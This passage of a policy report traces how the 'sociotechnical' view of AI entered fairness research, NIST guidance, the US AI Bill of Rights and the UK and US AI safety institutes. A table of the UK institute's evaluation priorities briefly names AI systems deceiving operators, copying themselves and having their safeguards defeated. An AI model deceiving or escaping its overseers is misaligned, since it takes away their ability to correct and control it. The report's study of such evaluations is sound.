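| Specification: deciding what the system is for | Involving enough people to be legitimate, or few enough to reach a decision | Agree on purpose, responsibilities and how to handle dissent |
| Featurization: deciding what the model can represent | Leaving out things that matter, or representing them badly | Let affected people challenge the assumptions, and reject features that predict well but are inappropriate |
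| Optimization: tuning and testing | Checking against the specification, or checking performance in real conditions | Test for the concerns people have raised, and revise the tests as new ones appear |
| Integration: putting the system to use | Letting people leave ("exit"), or letting them change the system ("voice") | Keep both possible, and assign responsibility for preventing and repairing harm |

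Amazon could have built limits on use into Rekognition from the start. It had tested the system mainly with common commercial tasks in mind, which left its performance in police work open to dispute. Once police use such a system in public places, the people it scans cannot leave as a dissatisfied customer can, so they depend more on being able to object. Under the framework that Dobbe and colleagues propose, developers should keep open the option of not building a system if disagreement persists. The framework does not specify how much disagreement is decisive, and they present it as a preliminary to work in particular fields, so it has no record of results to judge it by.

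### Whether the traps tell engineers what to build

An engineer could learn many ways to fail from both papers without learning what to build. The critics largely admit this. Selbst and colleagues say a standard computer science paper would offer technical solutions at this point, and they offer a process instead. Andrus and colleagues write that knowing the traps "does not provide the tools with which to anticipate or understand" the risks, and propose training graduate students in something like a medical or legal clinic. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, expects a sociotechnical approach to improve reasoning about what ethics can achieve in practice, but not to provide clear answers.

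Baxter and Sommerville (2011), in *Socio-technical systems*, observed that few developers practiced the older sociotechnical methods, even though the methods were widely credited with producing systems that users accept more readily. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011), in *Expectations and Reality*, criticized the belief that ever more sophisticated social analysis before design is the main way to meet users' needs. Much of the fit between software and work develops after installation, as people adapt both. The same criticism applies to a checklist that designers complete before they build.

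Some researchers responded with technical proposals. Chu (2021), in *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems*, proposed digital identities that people could use to dispute a system's decision through an independent system. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposed writing rules under which self-interested AI agents produce the outcome people want. In their example, two agents divide a cake, and the agent that cuts must choose second. The rule works because a host has already decided that equal shares are fair and can enforce the procedure. In a courtroom, the meaning of fairness is in dispute, so this approach risks falling back into the formalism trap.

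Giving up on technical work is no better an answer, and *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) counts such "abandonment" as a trap for critics. A more useful answer is to use the traps to help write requirements. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) turns them into an analysis with five elements: the part of the system under study, a fact about its setting that the designers left out, the resulting mismatch between the design and the place of use, the limitation this creates, and the likely consequence.

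They tried it on the tender documents for software that would match jobseekers with vacancies at the Dutch public employment agency. The documents promised better matches but set no measure or minimum standard of quality. Caseworkers could send feedback about matches, but it was unclear whether they could find out why the software had made them. The tender included no complaints procedure for jobseekers, and it covered privacy law in detail without mentioning discrimination law. An agency could address each omission with a contract term, such as a minimum accuracy for every group of jobseekers or an explanation with every match.

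This answers much of the objection, because a supplier can build to such terms. But nobody had yet built the software, so the study could not show that the omissions would cause harm or that correcting them would prevent it. The agency may also have had a complaints procedure that the tender did not mention. De Troya and colleagues drew on known failures of similar hiring tools, and they acknowledge that the analysis may not reveal every relevant fact. Like Leveson's constraints, the traps rule out certain failures but leave most of the design open.

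### From research papers to policy

Research and policy influenced each other. Dobbe and colleagues took their definitions of an AI system and its life cycle from principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. They also criticized the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law because it left the question of how to meet its requirements to technical standards or the provider's discretion. In their view, this deferred the disputed questions about what "safe" means.

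In 2024, Data & Society, the research institute where Selbst and boyd worked when they described the traps, published an explainer on a sociotechnical approach to AI policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already used the word in its 2022 guidance on bias in AI. Organizational designers and safety engineers had used it for decades, so its use in the guidance does not by itself prove that officials took it from the fairness researchers.

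## The first US government texts, 2021 to 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cited the fairness researchers before it adopted their term "sociotechnical". NIST is part of the US Commerce Department and develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, but it does not regulate companies. In June 2021 it published draft guidance for public comment, Special Publication 1270, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) wrote in the draft that the spread of AI into public life meant "extending our view from a mainly technical perspective" to include the surrounding social system. For this point they cited, among other works, the paper in which Selbst and colleagues had described the five traps.

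The same draft listed accuracy, privacy, safety and the other qualities needed for trust in AI as "technical characteristics". Nine months later, the final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), kept the sentence about extending the view but described the wider perspective as "socio-technical in nature" and relabeled the list "technical and socio-technical characteristics". According to FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, the final version was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as sociotechnical.

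### What the commenters wanted

Most of the advocacy groups that commented on the draft objected that it treated bias as a fault in software. The ACLU (2021) called the approach "overly tech-determinist" and made ten recommendations, the first of which was to name affected people as stakeholders at every stage. The draft had mentioned experts and end users. But when a tool screens reports of child abuse, the end user is a caseworker, and the family that the agency may separate has the most at stake.

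The ACLU also objected to NIST's stated aim of cultivating trust in AI, saying that NIST was asking the public to trust institutions that had not yet earned it. It cited a Gallup poll in which only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the criminal justice system, and 29% in large technology companies.

Some biases have no technical fix. *Comments of Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology* (2021), submitted to NIST, gave the example of mortgage applicants from poor and minority groups, who on average have shorter credit histories. A model's predictions about them are less precise, so it wrongly rejects more of them. The missing data do not exist, because past discrimination kept these people from borrowing. The center quoted Selbst and colleagues, who describe fairness as a property of social and legal systems, and urged NIST to cite more work of that kind.

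Misuse was another concern. The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) said that police officers routinely edit photographs before running them through facial recognition. A review of the software's design would not reveal this. The comment also said that NIST had neglected the question of whether to build such technology at all. Brooklyn Defender Services (2021) and other public defenders opposed publication of the draft.

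The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Letter to NIST on Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias* (2021) raised different concerns on behalf of businesses. It supported flexible, risk-based guidance and argued that a full review could cost more than it was worth when little was at stake. It also asked for more real examples and noted that testing in advance may be impossible in an emergency.

These disagreements reflected a difficulty, because NIST wanted methods that would work in any industry but also described bias as specific to context. It wanted general methods partly because nobody can predict where people will use an AI system. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) titled its first comment "Context-agnostic approach to AI". The final version still calls for techniques that apply across industries, but adds that teams must study the specific setting before they build.

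Reva Schwartz, the lead author, said in a NIST announcement that the main change was a new emphasis on the societal context in which people use AI, a point many commenters had made. She and her colleagues added case studies, a section on discrimination law and detailed advice on how organizations should govern AI. They strongly recommended engaging communities an AI system might affect before deciding to build it. But they kept the aim of cultivating trust and did not provide the framework the ACLU had requested for deciding when bias becomes intolerable.

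The draft already contained part of the idea. It advised teams to involve people from varied backgrounds and to reject tools based on pseudoscience instead of trying to remove their bias. The revision developed the idea further as well as adding the term.

### Three kinds of bias

The draft's glossary listed 37 kinds of bias alphabetically. In the final version, Schwartz and colleagues grouped them into three categories by where they come from.

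Systemic bias comes from the way institutions operate and can favor some groups even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Unequal access to health care, for example, can enter an AI system through the data. A program that uses past medical spending to predict who will need care underestimates the needs of African Americans, because they have had less access to care and so have spent less on it.

Statistical bias arises when a sample does not represent the population. If a developer trains a model on answers to an online questionnaire, people who are rarely online will be missing from the data. More or better data can often help, which is why engineers are most comfortable with this category.

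Human biases are systematic errors in people's judgment. The NIST announcement gives the example of officials who use a person's neighborhood to fill in missing information and become more likely to consider that person a suspect. Another human bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Schwartz and colleagues warn that people cannot remove such biases just by becoming aware of them.

They describe an advertising study that shows why examining the software can miss the cause of a harm. Researchers ran an advertisement for careers in science and engineering, meant for both women and men. Advertisers generally pay more to reach women, who make more household purchases, so a program that minimized costs showed the advertisement to over 20% more men than women. Someone reading the program's code would have found an instruction to save money and nothing about gender. An auditor would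 also have had to understand the advertising market to foresee the result.

A group average can also hide harm to an individual. A hiring test might rate disabled applicants as highly as other applicants on average, yet reject one qualified person because of a disability. That rejection may be illegal in the United States even if the group averages are equal. Schwartz and colleagues therefore treat fairness metrics as useful but insufficient, and note that an accurate AI system can still contribute to harm.

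They are equally doubtful about human review as a remedy. They write that relying on professionals downstream to act as a check on automated decisions "is not a viable approach", at least without substantial support from procedures and workplace culture. Apostol Vassilev, another co-author, told FedScoop that nobody knew whether the biases of people and machines weaken or amplify each other.

The guidance defines "socio-technical" as describing "how humans interact with technology within the broader societal context". This is looser than the Tavistock idea because it does not mention designing the social and technical parts together. The guidance goes further in its recommendations, which call for organizations to repeat impact assessments as an AI system changes, monitor it in use, let people appeal its decisions, and give experts outside the development team enough authority to demand changes.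 It also recommends making named people responsible for managing bias and rewarding staff for reducing risk.

The guidance includes no way to measure whether any of this works. It calls sociotechnical approaches to AI "an emerging area" and promises measurement techniques later. Cynthia Khoo of the Georgetown center, who praised the final version, told FedScoop that the real test would be whether it prevented anyone from building or deploying harmful technology.

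### From one category to every characteristic

Two days after publishing the bias guidance, NIST released the first draft of its broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law, as a voluntary guide for organizations managing the risks of AI. The draft used "socio-technical" as the heading for one class of characteristics. Over the next ten months, NIST changed what the term applied to.

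| Version | What NIST called sociotechnical | What happened to the other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, March 2022 | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias | Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security were "technical"; fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles" |
| Second draft, August 2022 | AI systems themselves | The separate classes disappeared, and NIST linked "many" characteristics directly to society and human behavior |
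| Final version, January 2023 | AI systems, "inherently", and all the characteristics of trustworthy AI | None remained purely technical |

The first draft defined technical characteristics as those under the direct control of designers and developers. According to the summary in *NIST will cultivate trust in AI by developing a framework* (2022), sociotechnical characteristics concerned how people use or perceive AI systems. The draft already counted safety as sociotechnical, but it mistakenly treated accuracy and robustness as different in kind.

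Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 96% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. It would be right 92% of the time in a hospital where three-quarters of the patients are under 65, but 84% of the time in one where only a quarter are. The developer can influence the tool's error rate for each age group but not who comes to each hospital, so the developer does not fully control the tool's accuracy.

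A careful technical test would measure accuracy on the right mix of patients, but the tester must also know what counts as a correct answer. If the tool predicts medical spending and the hospital wants to know about medical need, a test against spending records will give a high score for the wrong task. Deciding which outcome to measure requires knowledge of the hospital and a judgment about its purpose.

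The same applies to robustness, or how well a system works when conditions change. A developer can test a tool on blurred images or misspelled words, but needs to know the workplace to choose which changes matter. SP 1270 describes a German hiring tool that gave applicants higher scores when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf, an effect that an engineer can easily test for once somebody has thought of it.

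Under the final framework, laboratory tests still provide evidence about every characteristic, but organizations have to ask whether that evidence holds where the system is used. The framework therefore does not support having one team certify accuracy in a laboratory and leave the social questions to others, as a separate technical class for accuracy would allow.

The change had drawbacks. The first draft gave readers some indication of who could control what, and a project manager could use it to decide where engineers needed help. If every characteristic is sociotechnical, the word no longer distinguishes one from another. The final framework partly makes up for this by assigning tasks to designers, operators, evaluators and others across an AI system's life.

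It also left unclear what has these characteristics. NIST defined an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system", but called accountability one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In notes on the August 2022 draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected that a machine cannot be accountable, although the organization behind it can. He described bias and privacy as human constructs that AI systems affect, not characteristics of the systems. In the final version, NIST called all the characteristics "socio-technical system attributes". This answers McClean's objection if the system includes the organization, but NIST kept a definition of AI system that covers only the machine.

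McClean's second objection applies to sociotechnical thinking more generally. The August draft said that AI systems were not inherently bad or risky and that context often determined whether harm occurred. McClean asked whether a system trained on harmful data would be bad in any context. A supporter of the framework can accept that some systems are bad in every context and still hold that harm depends on both the technology and its setting.

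### What the framework asks organizations to do

The final framework divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organization sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under "map", it studies the purpose and setting of an AI system, and under "measure", it assesses the risks. Under "manage", it decides what to do about them, including whether to proceed with the system.

Several provisions put the sociotechnical idea into practice. Under them, designers should consider the sociotechnical implications of their decisions, and evaluators should demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to deployment. Organizations should define the roles of people who work with or oversee AI, compare the system with workable non-AI alternatives, and plan how to retire it. In October 2022, Grant and Xu of the ACLU had reported that their organization wanted guidance on retirement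 and alternatives, and more attention to affected communities.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework accepts that society shapes every characteristic of an AI system, but it does not give the people affected a right to take part in decisions. It tells organizations to consult affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organization that creates a risk can decide that the risk is too small to need consultation.

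NIST accepted transparency more readily. New America, a think tank, had asked NIST in its comments on the bias draft to add transparency to the necessary characteristics. The first draft of the framework included it as a guiding principle, and the second made it a full characteristic.

The framework remains voluntary, and NIST has since begun to revise it. Organizations can adopt its vocabulary without changing how they test. NIST warned against using the framework as a checklist, which discourages mechanical use but also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company has failed to follow it.

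### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House addressed the rights of affected people more directly. In October 2021 Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, who led its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), called in *Wired* for a bill of rights for a world powered by AI. The office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of panels, meetings and public submissions. Nelson led the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, two of the researchers who had described the five traps, worked on it at OSTP.

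The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consultation, testing before deployment, and monitoring in use |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Representative data, accessible design, and tests for unequal effects |
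| Data privacy | Collection limited to what the context requires, meaningful consent, and checks on surveillance |
| Notice and explanation | Clear notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of how it affected the outcome |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | A way to opt out where appropriate, and quick access to a person who can correct problems |

A longer technical companion explains how developers and agencies could meet these expectations. The document opens with a legal notice that it is non-binding and not US government policy. According to the notice, some government uses may call for applying the principles only in part or not at all.

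The word "sociotechnical" appears in the technical companion but not in the five principles. In the companion's discussion of algorithmic discrimination, OSTP summarizes NIST's three categories of bias and notes that Special Publication 1270 takes a "socio-technical perspective". The word describes NIST's guidance, and the passage does not define the White House's own approach.

### Provisions that carry the idea

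The Blueprint nevertheless applies the sociotechnical idea in detail. Under the Blueprint, developers should consult affected communities, especially before introducing an AI system or making a large change to it. Tests should reproduce the conditions of deployment as closely as possible and take account of the people who operate the system or review its decisions. The system may need new tests when it is deployed at a new site. Developers should compare its results with those of the existing procedure, even if that procedure relies on people, and consider not deploying the system.

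A hospital case in the technical companion shows why such tests are needed. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and that its false alarms contributed to alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings. A test of the predictions alone could reveal the false alarms, but not how staff would respond to them.

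Monitoring should continue for as long as the system is in use and should cover both the technology and its human operators. It should check whether predictions were right as well as whether the operator thought so, because an operator who trusts the machine too much will also tend to report that it is accurate.

The fifth principle deals with people for whom an automated system does not work. Colorado's unemployment benefits program, for example, required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. Applicants without one had no ready human alternative and could lose access to benefits. The Blueprint calls for an accessible way to reach a human decision-maker without unreasonable delay, and for training against excessive trust in automation so that human reviewers do not simply repeat the machine's decision.

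These provisions make the descriptive, methodological and normative claims together. NIST used the word "sociotechnical" far more often but was more hesitant about giving affected people a say.

### Too weak or too broad

*Wired* called the Blueprint toothless against large technology companies because no company had to follow it. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann told the magazine that the Blueprint avoided acknowledging that justice may sometimes require not using AI at all. The text mentions non-deployment only as a possible result of testing a particular system, and it does not name any technologies that nobody should build. A senior official replied that the purpose was to protect people's rights and opportunities, not to prohibit any type of technology.

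The critics who called the document weak were right on their main point, since people harmed by an AI system gained no new right they could enforce in court. This is partly because OSTP advises the president and has no power to make law. It could offer principles for agencies and legislators to adopt.

Others thought the office had gone too far. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation, argued that existing laws already protected Americans from discrimination and unlawful surveillance, whether or not a computer was involved. The office also defined "automated system" very broadly, to cover any software or process that used computation to make or aid decisions, which could include a simple spreadsheet.

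OSTP had limited the principles to systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to services, so most spreadsheets would fall outside them. A wide definition also makes sociotechnical sense, because people denied housing by a spreadsheet need an explanation and an appeal as much as people denied it by a neural network. Castro's argument is stronger where an existing law already provides both, but weaker where people cannot discover that an automated system was involved, because they would then find it hard to use a right to challenge discrimination.

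Federal agencies later had to follow some of the same practices. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget to draw on the Blueprint and NIST's framework to set minimum requirements for government AI that affected rights or safety. The office issued the requirements in March 2024, and they included tests in realistic conditions, monitoring, consultation with affected communities and human review of adverse decisions.

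The Blueprint has no official force today. It was removed from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, and the National Archives preserves a copy. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the budget office replaced its requirements in April 2025. The replacement still required agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, seek feedback from users and the public, and offer people a way to appeal.

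## How the UK and US safety institutes took up the idea, 2023 to 2024

The UK and US governments both announced AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK's first documents used the word "sociotechnical" in its institute's mission, while the first US documents included it in a list of skills that outside organizations might contribute.

### Five uses in the UK's founding paper

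The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented Parliament with the government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The word "sociotechnical" appears in it five times.

Two of the uses come from one passage about the institute's mission, which appears in both Donelan's foreword and the main text. Its purpose is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. To do this, the institute will build "sociotechnical infrastructure" that helps people understand the risks of advanced AI and makes it possible to govern the technology.

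The government did not explain what this infrastructure was. Judging by the activities in the rest of the paper, it includes methods for testing AI systems, staff who can use them, and ways for companies, researchers and the public to share what they know. For example, the institute might help create a process for the public to report harms from AI systems in use, or collect data on how people use them. In Leveson's theory of safety as control, such information has to reach the top of the hierarchy before anyone there can act on it.

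The third use is in the introduction, where the government argues that states need "their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". At the time, most tests of the most advanced AI took place inside the companies that built it, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about national security. These are reasons for governments to have their own experts, but they would hold even if all the experts were engineers. The paper gives no separate reason for sociotechnical expertise.

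The fourth use of the term is the only one that names a method. In a list of possible research projects, the government suggests "multidisciplinary sociotechnical evaluations" of effects on society that are diffuse and hard to measure. It says the institute "may" develop these evaluations, or work instead on a project about why testers underestimate what AI systems can do. Capability evaluations, by contrast, were already under way in 2023.

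### How the UK defined the word

The fifth use is a definition: "Considering both technical and social aspects of an issue, and their interactions." Because it includes interactions between the two, it is closer to the older sociotechnical tradition than NIST's 2022 definition was, which covered how people interact with technology in society. But the UK government left out joint optimization, which means designing the technical and social sides together.

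The government gives two examples with its definition. AI systems can magnify biases in their training data, and can cheaply produce realistic false content that may lower people's trust in true information. Both examples support the descriptive claim that harm arises from the interaction between technology and society. The government adds that safety measures, such as testing for bias, require expertise "beyond the technical", a version of the methodological claim.

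The normative claim, that affected people should have a say, appears in a much weaker form. Among the tools the institute could build, the government mentions platforms for gathering "collective input" into how developers train models and assess risks, and processes that allow broader input into "core development decisions". The paper does not require the institute or developers to use them.

The government also defined an AI system as a "complete hardware and software setup", which leaves out the people who operate it, and an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. But the government's definition of AI safety includes social and economic harms to groups and nations, which depend partly on people. An evaluator following these definitions would examine hardware and software to learn about such harms. The evaluator can learn about them this way by also studying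 how people use the system, but the definition of an evaluation does not require this.

### Four priorities for evaluation

The government chose four areas for the institute's early evaluations. Each depends partly on people, as the last column shows.

| Priority | What the institute planned to examine | What also depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, chemical or biological science, disinformation, or getting weapons | Whether the attacker could have managed without AI |
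| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, bias, and effects on democracy and trust | How people use the system and how far they rely on it |
| System safety and security | Ways of defeating an AI system's safeguards | How much skill and effort attackers bring |
| Loss of control | Ability to deceive operators, copy itself, or adapt when people intervene | Whether overseers notice and can still act |

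Societal impacts was the only one of the four priorities for which the government planned to use evidence from after release, such as usage data and incident reports. But the institute's early work on misuse shows that the other priorities could be sociotechnical too.

Before the summit, the AI Safety Institute (2024) worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to find out whether language models make cyberattacks easier for novices. Experts divided an attack into tasks and scored the models against experts on each one. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But they did not compare novices who had a model with novices who did not, so the scores could not show how much difference the model made. In related work, the institute noted that models were often wrong and might make a novice less capable.

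The institute planned to address this with what it called human uplift evaluations, which compare what people can do with an AI system and what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Because people are part of the test, such a study is at least partly sociotechnical, although it concerns weapons or hacking and would not normally be classed as research on societal impacts.

### What the UK institute could not do

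The UK institute was not a regulator. The UK government wrote that the institute would not declare any AI system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests and imposed no conditions on companies. The government would also have to ask companies for access to their models.

The government said it refused to certify AI systems because evaluations might fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities or to show that its safeguards work. These are weaknesses in testing the technology itself, and better tests could reduce them. Someone who accepts the sociotechnical idea might welcome the refusal for a broader reason, which is that a test before release cannot show what will happen in a hospital or a bank.

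In Leveson's terms, the institute could supply feedback but could not enforce a constraint. If its staff found a serious hazard, they could warn the company and the government, but the company or the government would have to act. In February 2024, the institute described its role as "a secondary check". It kept the details of its methods secret so that companies could not tune their models to the tests, but this made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests covered the right things.

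### Work on societal impacts in the first year

In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024) called its first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". He applied the phrase to the whole testing program, which covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Four days later, the institute published its approach to evaluations, which repeated much of the founding mission but replaced "sociotechnical infrastructure" with a reference to "world-class experts". Policy is unlikely to have changed in four days, so the word's disappearance from one document is weak evidence about what an institute is doing.

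The institute's hiring is better evidence. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts, with a team that included behavioral and social scientists. But Hogarth measured the institute's growth mainly by the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168. That total excluded experience in other fields, such as the sociology of hospitals.

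The institute had already done some work on bias for the summit. It repeated an earlier study of image generators with a newer and wider range of models, and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for a picture of "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

The AI Safety Institute also designed a new test for bias in career advice. It chose careers because they affect earnings, so biased advice could plausibly cost the user money. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and changed only their sex or their parents' occupations. A language model, acting as a friend, then recommended a career to each. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were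 less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%.

The test used a technical method to study a social question, since no teenager took part. The effect on real careers would depend on how many people follow the advice. If one teenager in ten did what the model recommends and the rest chose as they would have anyway, the 80-point gap in recommendations would produce an 8-point gap in careers. That gap could shrink or grow if teenagers first discussed the advice with a parent or teacher. The institute acknowledged this limitation and said that its next studies would draw on realistic user behavior.

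In March 2024, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 UK adults about text chatbots for the AI Safety Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* To offset people's tendency to agree with survey statements, half the respondents saw each statement and half saw its opposite. For customer service chatbots, 68% wanted it made clear whether they were dealing with a human. Most respondents (61%) opposed chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, but only 26% objected to "happy to help". Most (65%) also opposed people forming relationships with AI, even to relieve loneliness.

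The institute said it wanted the survey to help ensure that what counts as "safe" behavior "isn't decided by researchers or policymakers alone". This is similar to Dobbe and colleagues' argument that people have to settle the meaning of "safe" together. A survey is a modest way of doing that, since respondents could not discuss the questions and no developer had to follow the results. On several questions, the most common answer was "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know", so many people did not yet have a view for developers to follow.

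The first test results that the AI Safety Institute published, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. In the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), however, Hogarth wrote that "many of the risks from AI won't be inherent to the model" and would come from its deployment in a particular context. At a summit in Seoul in May, Donelan announced a new program to make society more resilient.

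The program offered grants for "systemic AI safety", which the AI Safety Institute defined as understanding and reducing the wider risks of deploying AI. The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives the example of cyberattacks. Capability evaluators measure how much a model could help an attacker, while systemic safety researchers study how vulnerable a power grid or hospital network is and how to protect it. Researchers could also study what happens when schools, hospitals or banks adopt AI, or when AI agents from different developers interact. The institute wrote that this work would require understanding the "human and social aspects" of each sector and a more holistic approach to system safety, and cited Dobbe's chapter. The word "sociotechnical" appears in the document only in the titles of works cited in the footnotes.

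The AI Safety Institute's systemic safety grants clearly took up the sociotechnical idea without using the word, but they also separated research on society from research on models. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explains that the grants would support research on how society can manage change "instead of focusing on the safety of models themselves", which remained the job of the institute's own evaluators. If one team studies models and other teams study hospitals, someone still has to examine how doctors' checking of a model's output changes when the model improves. A grant could fund that research, but the institute's in-house tests would not include it.

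The government set aside a small budget of £8.5 million, of which £4 million would pay for about 20 projects in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The scheme opened in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

In its first-year review, the AI Safety Institute listed societal impacts among the subjects of its tests. It reported that it had evaluated 16 models but did not say how many of them it had tested for societal impacts. Its mission was now to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The review does not use the word "sociotechnical".

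### The American list of skills

The US institute was part of NIST, which had described all the characteristics of trustworthy AI as sociotechnical ten months earlier. Yet the word appears only once in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), an early notice inviting companies, universities and nonprofit organizations to work with the new institute. The notice lists "socio-technical methodologies" among 17 areas of expertise that members could offer, along with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave), economic analysis and psychometrics.

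NIST asked each member for expertise in "one or more" of the areas, so the list did not guarantee that any member would bring sociotechnical methods or that the institute would use them. Part of the idea appears in one of the consortium's nine tasks, exploring "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", including how people make sense of AI in different contexts. The other tasks mostly concern guidelines, tests, secure development and workforce skills.

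The notice also refers repeatedly to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which members were to help put into practice. This may matter more than the list of skills, because an organization that followed the framework would have to study the setting in which an AI system is used, even if none of its staff specialized in sociotechnical methods.

The US institute published its strategic vision on May 21, 2024. The word "sociotechnical" does not appear in it, but the institute called for assessments of models' capabilities, how people interact with the models, and their impacts on society. That is a fair summary of what a sociotechnical evaluation should cover, and the wording is firmer than that of the UK paper, which used "may".

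The institute used "ecosystem" to mean a network of organizations that do safety work. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke in an interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), of a "robust ecosystem of researchers, academics, inhouse evaluators at the labs" who needed clear guidance on testing. This meaning leaves out people such as patients and benefits claimants. It differs from what this report calls the ecosystem view, in which people choose and judge technical safety work by its effect on everyone involved, including deployers, users, regulators and the people affected.

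Kelly also described a narrower focus than the strategic vision suggests. She said the institute concentrated on "the underlying frontier models" because existing regulators already had powers over uses such as lending and hiring. The institute, like its UK counterpart, was not a regulator. Its new draft guidance covered deliberate misuse of advanced models, for example to create chemical weapons or launch cyberattacks.

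A new institute with few staff had good reason to leave lending to the regulators that understood it. But this division of work is safe only if the institute and the regulators share information. A banking regulator might find that one lender's AI system discriminates but not learn that employers have the same problem with the same model. The institute could trace the fault to the model, but only if regulators told it what they had found.

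### Advice to treat safety as an expansive field

A month after the institute's launch, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, pressed for a wider approach. Its members came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic, and from universities, the labor movement and research groups. The committee said in its *Recommendation* (2023) that safety standards would require research on the "sociotechnical aspects" of AI systems as organizations put them to use. It also warned against leaving critical work entirely to the consortium's volunteers, and asked that the institute get enough money to lead the research itself.

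In February 2024, Data & Society (2024) also urged NIST to use sociotechnical research methods in its guidance on generative AI, arguing that they could reveal discrimination and paths to accountability that purely quantitative methods miss.

On March 5, 2024, NAIAC heard from two panels of experts, including Joshua Kroll, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It published *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) in May. The committee took its definition of a sociotechnical system, which includes the organizations behind the technology, from a draft of the paper on industrial disasters that Kroll and colleagues later published. Janet Haven, who directed Data & Society, helped prepare the document.

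The committee distinguished two ways for AI to be unsafe. It can make a technical error, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians. It can also work as designed and still cause harm, as when a criminal uses a language model to write convincing phishing messages. A test for errors would catch only the first kind of problem. The committee added that people may trust an AI system too much to notice its mistakes, which makes even technical errors more dangerous.

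The committee therefore advised the institute to approach safety as "an expansive field", with standards covering near-term and long-term risks, simple decision systems and frontier models, and technical failures and effects on society. It also wanted the government to fund sociotechnical evaluation methods, citing a count in which 86% of generative AI evaluations tested only what a system could do.

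This was a compromise between groups that often disagree. The committee accepted that AI safety includes preparing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but also reported that some speakers considered the evidence for catastrophic risks "largely speculative". It warned against focusing on any one kind of risk at the expense of others.

The advice to be "expansive" gave the institute little help in choosing what to do first, because an agency that can afford only five studies cannot cover every risk. The case for more sociotechnical methods is stronger than the case for covering every subject, because such methods can improve even a narrow program. For example, an institute that studied only cyberattacks would learn more by observing attackers and defenders than by testing models alone.

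### How Society and Technology became Safety and Security

NIST held a workshop on November 17, 2023, to plan the consortium's work. Reva Schwartz, the lead author of NIST's guidance on bias, was one of the presenters. NIST's slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, list four proposed working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and "Society and Technology".

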